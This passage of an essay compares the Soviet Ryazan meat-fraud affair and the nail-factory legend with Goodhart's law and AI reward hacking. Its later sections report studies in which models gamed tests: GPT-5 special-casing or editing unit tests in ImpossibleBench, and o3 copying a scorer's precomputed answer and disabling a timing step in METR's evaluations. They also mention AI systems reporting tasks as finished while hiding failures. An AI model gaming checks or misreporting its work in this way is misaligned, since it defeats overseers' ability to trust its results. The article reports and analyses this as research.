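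Gorlizki explains the affair by trust, by which he means a reasoned expectation that other people will cooperate even when they might gain by refusing. An official would risk a false receipt only if he expected everyone else involved to cover for him.

Larionov had spent a decade building such relationships. He boasted in January 1959 that no party official under him had received a reprimand in five years. Gorlizki identifies 18 district first secretaries whom Larionov favoured in 1956, 15 of whom were still in post in May 1960. The five districts with the most paper meat all had leaders from the core of this group. Larionov also protected them. When a statistical inspector found irregularities in Sasovo, the district's first secretary complained to Larionov, who had the inspector fired.

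Kirov had 42 districts, and Pcheliakov replaced 40 first secretaries in 1954–55 and another 42 between 1956 and 1959. Some lost their jobs for poor short-term results, or for being out of the office when he arrived unannounced. Few people there had reason to risk prosecution for him or for one another, and many informed on him. The Central Committee received 5,281 complaints from Kirov in 1960, and local officials started their own inquiries into padding before Moscow did. With so many people looking for evidence against him, Kirov's low fraud figures are unlikely to merely reflect a lack of scrutiny.

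### What two regions can prove

The comparison shows that a demanding target and a bullying leader were not enough to produce fraud on Ryazan's scale. It is weaker evidence that trust made the difference, because the regions also differed in other ways. Larionov had powerful protectors in Moscow, and he had personally promised Khrushchev to triple deliveries, a promise famous across the country.

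Kirov's experience in 1960 partly addresses the second difference. Pcheliakov pledged 130,000 tons at the start of the year and raised the pledge to 180,000 in April without consulting his colleagues. The head of the regional government later said that slaughtering every animal in Kirov would not have been enough to meet it. Padding did spread, and the Russian Bureau found it in 19 of the region's 28 districts. But the most reliable reports put the amount of meat that existed only on paper at no more than 895 tons in the first half of the year.

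The evidence on loyalty also has problems. Gorlizki chose the 18 Ryazan secretaries partly because Larionov had backed them over several years, so some of their stability results from how they were selected. The Kirov figures, by contrast, cover every district. The five districts with the most paper meat were also large suppliers. As a share of deliveries, paper meat was above the regional average of about 11 percent in three of them and below it in the other two. Cheating could also have been a cause of long careers and not only a result, because officials who reported success were less likely to lose their jobs.

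Tula adds a third case, though Kometchikov does not use it to test the trust argument. Official records there show only a few hundred tons of padding. That figure is probably too low, given what the cattle inspectors found, but even several times as much would be small beside Ryazan's total. Tula also shows that a target can do serious harm without large-scale forgery. Besides slaughtering breeding stock, officials used up the meat reserved for the last quarter of 1960 because they expected the pledge to produce plenty by year's end. Meat disappeared from the shops in October, and residents of the city of Tula travelled to Moscow to buy food.

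Harrison provides the best evidence for the country as a whole. His cases peak in 1960, and the party's investigators admitted that they had paid little attention to padding at the time, so the peak was probably a real wave of fraud rather than a crackdown. Harrison attributes it partly to managers copying others who made inflated claims and got away with it. Pcheliakov explained his own pledges in much the same way, saying it was "hard to restrain myself" when Kostroma, Gorky, Tula and Ryazan were all promising two or three plans.

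Harrison also found that schemes like Ryazan's paper meat, in which buyers and sellers colluded, involved more than 12 people on average, while other types involved five at most. Medium-sized groups are rare among the detected cases. He infers that they were the best at avoiding detection because they were large enough to cover for one another but small enough to stay loyal. This evidence is indirect, since nobody can count the frauds that investigators missed, but it fits Gorlizki's account and suggests why Ryazan's secret did not last. Larionov's friendships could hold together a few dozen officials, but the third plan needed hundreds of people, including village shopkeepers and farm accountants who owed him nothing.

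## Who cites the affair, and does its lesson carry over to AI?

Few people outside Soviet history cite the affair, and no published paper or essay appears to use it as an example of Goodhart's law. Historians cite it to explain how the Soviet system worked. Gorlizki describes two usual accounts. In one, leaders such as Khrushchev and Larionov forced their pet projects on servile officials. In the other, the officials were carried away by the utopian mood of the late 1950s. His own account adds trust as a factor. None of the three accounts is mainly about the choice of measure.

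In writing about AI, the Ryazan affair comes up in a comment thread. The economist James Miller (2026) posted the essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* in January on LessWrong, a forum known for discussion of AI risk. The essay pairs thirteen risks from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with cases from history and biology. One of the risks is reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Miller's precedents for it include the Chinese milk scandal, in which buyers tested milk powder for nitrogen as a stand-in for protein and suppliers added melamine, a nitrogen-rich chemical. They also include a Soviet factory that had a target in tons of nails and made "a few huge, unusable nails". Miller gives no source for the nail story.

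A reader who found the nail story improbable looked it up and reported that it came from a cartoon. Another reader agreed, said reality was "far more shocking", and gave Ryazan as the real case.

One commenter in the thread then exaggerated the affair, writing that Larionov had ordered the slaughter of "almost all cattle". Even the unverified popular figure for the herd's decline is 65 percent, and the region was still delivering livestock in 1960, though it may have bought some of it elsewhere. Another commenter thought that Larionov, a poorly educated man, had taken Khrushchev's slogan about overtaking America "too literally". But Larionov doubled his original pledge for 1959 when an envoy from Moscow asked him to. The opening of Wikipedia's *Ryazan miracle*, which the thread linked to, also leaves out the envoy, attributing the ambitious plans to Khrushchev and the promise to Larionov.

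### The nail factory

The earliest known version of the nail story is a joke, a cartoon by V. Vasilyev that the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed in 1954. It shows a gigantic nail. A worker asks who needs a nail like that, and the factory boss replies that this is unimportant and the main thing is that they have fulfilled the nail plan at one stroke.

Contributors to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a website where people check popular claims, have looked for a real factory behind the nail factory story. Their best lead is a 1957 *Newsweek* item about a nail factory at "Kubishev" on the Volga, presumably Kuibyshev, now Samara. According to *Newsweek*, the manager's quota was set by number, so he made only small nails. When builders ran short of large ones, planners changed the quota to weight, and he made only large nails.

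The *Newsweek* passage names a city but no manager, factory or date. It appeared three years after the cartoon, so the magazine may have repeated a joke as news, as one contributor suspected. Another replied that the cartoonist could have been exaggerating something that had really happened. Nobody seems to have settled the matter or identified the factory.

By 1964 the story had become a hypothetical. Time's *Russia* described what a nail factory would do if planners counted its nails, weighed them or valued them in rubles. If they used rubles, Russia would get "its first Solid Gold Nail Factory". Later versions present the story as fact again and change the details. Curated SQL's *Goodhart's Law and KPIs* quotes a writer who dates the nail quotas to 1974, twenty years after the cartoon. Econlife (2021), an economics blog, prints a cartoon of a giant nail with a different caption, which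 the blogger had heard from someone else. LessWrong's wiki entry *Goodhart's Law*, last edited in July 2026, tells the story about a factory that made tiny shoes.

There is better evidence than the joke that the problem was real. An answer on Skeptics Stack Exchange cites the book *Planning Problems in the USSR* on a chemical-equipment factory in Tambov, which avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its output was measured by weight. *Time* also reported that workers at the Moscow Cable Factory cut its copper consumption by 260 tons in a year. But the 1963 plan had also set the factory a scrap-metal quota, which was now 590 tons more than it could deliver, so it had to pay a fine of $102,000.

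Khrushchev knew that plan targets could distort production. In *An Economic History of the USSR*, the economic historian Alec Nove cites Khrushchev's complaints, printed in *Pravda* on 2 July 1959, that factories made chandeliers too heavy because their plans were in tons. Ryazan was then halfway through its own campaign, with a target also set in tons.

Ryazan is much better documented than the nail factory. Historians have transcripts of closed meetings, the names of the officials and a breakdown of the tonnage, including how much meat existed only on paper in each district. But the nail story takes one sentence to tell, while Ryazan requires an explanation of procurement receipts and village cooperatives.

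The two stories also illustrate different failures. The nail factory makes the nails it reports, but its planners chose a bad unit. They could improve matters by ordering particular sizes. A better unit would not have stopped Ryazan from reporting meat that didn't exist, because an official can write a false receipt in tons, rubles or head of cattle.

### Gaming the score and changing it

AI researchers make a similar distinction. In specification gaming, an AI system meets its objective as written but misses what its designers wanted. In reward tampering, the system changes the measurement or the reward instead of doing the task. The reward is the score that developers use in training to strengthen some behaviors and weaken others. *AI Safety II*, a blog post on Goodhart's law from the company Synthesis AI, treats reward tampering as one of several ways the law appears in machine learning.

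Ryazan's slaughter of breeding cows and its purchases from other regions resemble specification gaming. Ryazan had pledged to deliver meat, and a pig bought in another region counted as much toward the pledge as one raised locally.

Meat that existed only on paper is closer to reward tampering, since false receipts raised the total without any actual cattle. The match is loose, though, because the farms put false entries into the count but didn't change the counting rules. Larionov came closer to tampering with the measurement itself when he had Moscow's statisticians recalled.

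A third resemblance is in what people did not tell their superiors. The district secretaries who promised Larionov a third plan did not mention that they lacked the cattle. An AI system can similarly report a task as finished without mentioning what went wrong.

Researchers have documented both specification gaming and tampering in AI systems. In October 2025 Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks. They took existing tasks, each with a written description of what the code should do and automatic tests to check it, and altered the tests to contradict the description. Code that followed the description would fail, so a model could pass only by taking a shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one version. Some shortcuts were specification gaming, such as writing code that gave the expected answer only for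 the cases in the test, and others were tampering, such as editing the tests.

This is close to Larionov's position in October 1959, when he had a target he could not reach honestly and a count he could influence. Zhong and colleagues also tried letting the models stop and refer the problem to a person, and GPT-5 then cheated much less. According to Aristov, Khrushchev offered Ryazan a similar way out at the Kremlin, but Larionov did not take it.

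METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, described a clearer case of tampering in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025. Its testers asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast version of a program and scored the result partly by running time. In one attempt, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out and returned it as its own. It also disabled a step that the timer needed to measure speed correctly. METR found cheating in about 30 percent of o3's attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1 percent of those at a broader set of software tasks. The testers thought the main reason for the difference was that o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks.

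### Where the parallel breaks

Ryazan's officials acted under threat of losing their jobs and party membership. A model has no career to protect, but its training can explain its cheating even if it feels no fear. In one common kind of training, developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts and adjust the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. If a shortcut scores well and nobody catches it, the model becomes more likely to use it again.

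The remedies therefore differ. Soviet leaders could punish officials or appeal to their honesty, and in 1960 they mostly chose the second. A developer can change the scoring and retrain the model, which is more direct but works only if the developer has noticed the shortcut.

The officials also knew that Khrushchev wanted real meat, but o3 could also recognize that a shortcut was unwanted, at least when asked. After it had cheated on one task, METR's testers asked it ten times whether its approach matched what the user had intended, and all ten answers were no. Chachin weighed the damage to the herd when he warned Larionov against a third plan, but these answers don't show that o3 weighed the user's wishes while it was cheating.

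The biggest difference is that Ryazan's officials depended on one another's silence, while a model that edits its own tests needs no accomplices. The trust that Gorlizki uses to explain Ryazan's fraud therefore does little to explain cheating by an AI system working alone, though something like it might matter where several systems check one another's work.

This makes cheating by AI easier to carry out and, in one respect, harder to catch. Moscow learned of Ryazan's fraud partly because people inside the scheme wrote letters, as Evtiukhin did from the Skopin procurement office. A single model has no colleagues who could report it. But testers can give it the same task hundreds of times and examine a record of each attempt, whereas the commission that went to Ryazan had to reconstruct one year from receipts, many of them false.

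The behavior of the people reading the figures carries over more directly, because those people are still human. Moscow's agriculture secretary resented the warning of May 1959 because it discredited a region the leadership was promoting. Managers at an AI company may be just as reluctant to question a high score on a test they have advertised. However, they face more outside scrutiny than Larionov did, from groups such as METR.

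### What a chosen example can prove

Miller describes his precedents as "rough coordinates on a map of how power behaves" when people connect it to strong optimization that they cannot reliably align with their interests. He says that superintelligence will not replay any of them exactly. One reader planned to use the essay whenever someone asked how an AI could take over, because it gave concrete cases instead of a general claim.

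Ryazan could do the same for reward hacking. It shows that intelligent people who understood a goal could spend a year destroying the means of reaching it while their reported score tripled. This happened even though many inspectors and newspapers were watching.

The best objection in the thread was that Miller had left out the successful defenses. The commenter pointed out that cancer and parasites have not wiped out life, and that most companies serve their shareholders reasonably well even though executives could enrich themselves instead. A list of failures is weak evidence of danger unless the writer also explains why the usual defenses would not work against AI. Someone agreed in a reply that the essay would have been stronger with examples of successful defenses.

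The objection applies to Ryazan too. The affair is famous because it was extreme. Kirov was under similar pressure but invented far less meat, and so did Tula, according to the official records that Kometchikov found. Someone who knew only about Ryazan would badly overestimate how much meat Soviet regions typically invented. The less dramatic cases of Kirov and Tula would be better places to look for what limits such fraud.

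*Take Goodhart Seriously*, a paper from October 2025, argues that Goodhart failures are a danger in AI without relying on historical cases. It rejects the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption", roughly the belief that a trained system does what its stated objective asks. A system can fall short because the model may be unable to represent the ideal behavior (approximation error), it learns from limited data (estimation error), and training may not find the best solution available (optimization error). Developers also cannot translate everything they want into a formal objective. The paper concludes that without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can distinguish them from gaps that lead to a Goodhart failure under strong optimization.

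If that is right, it applies to every trained system, which anecdotes could not establish. But it shows only that a breakdown can't be ruled out, not that one is likely. Researchers have to count to learn how often models cheat. METR did this, and its counts for o3 differed about fortyfold between two sets of tasks.
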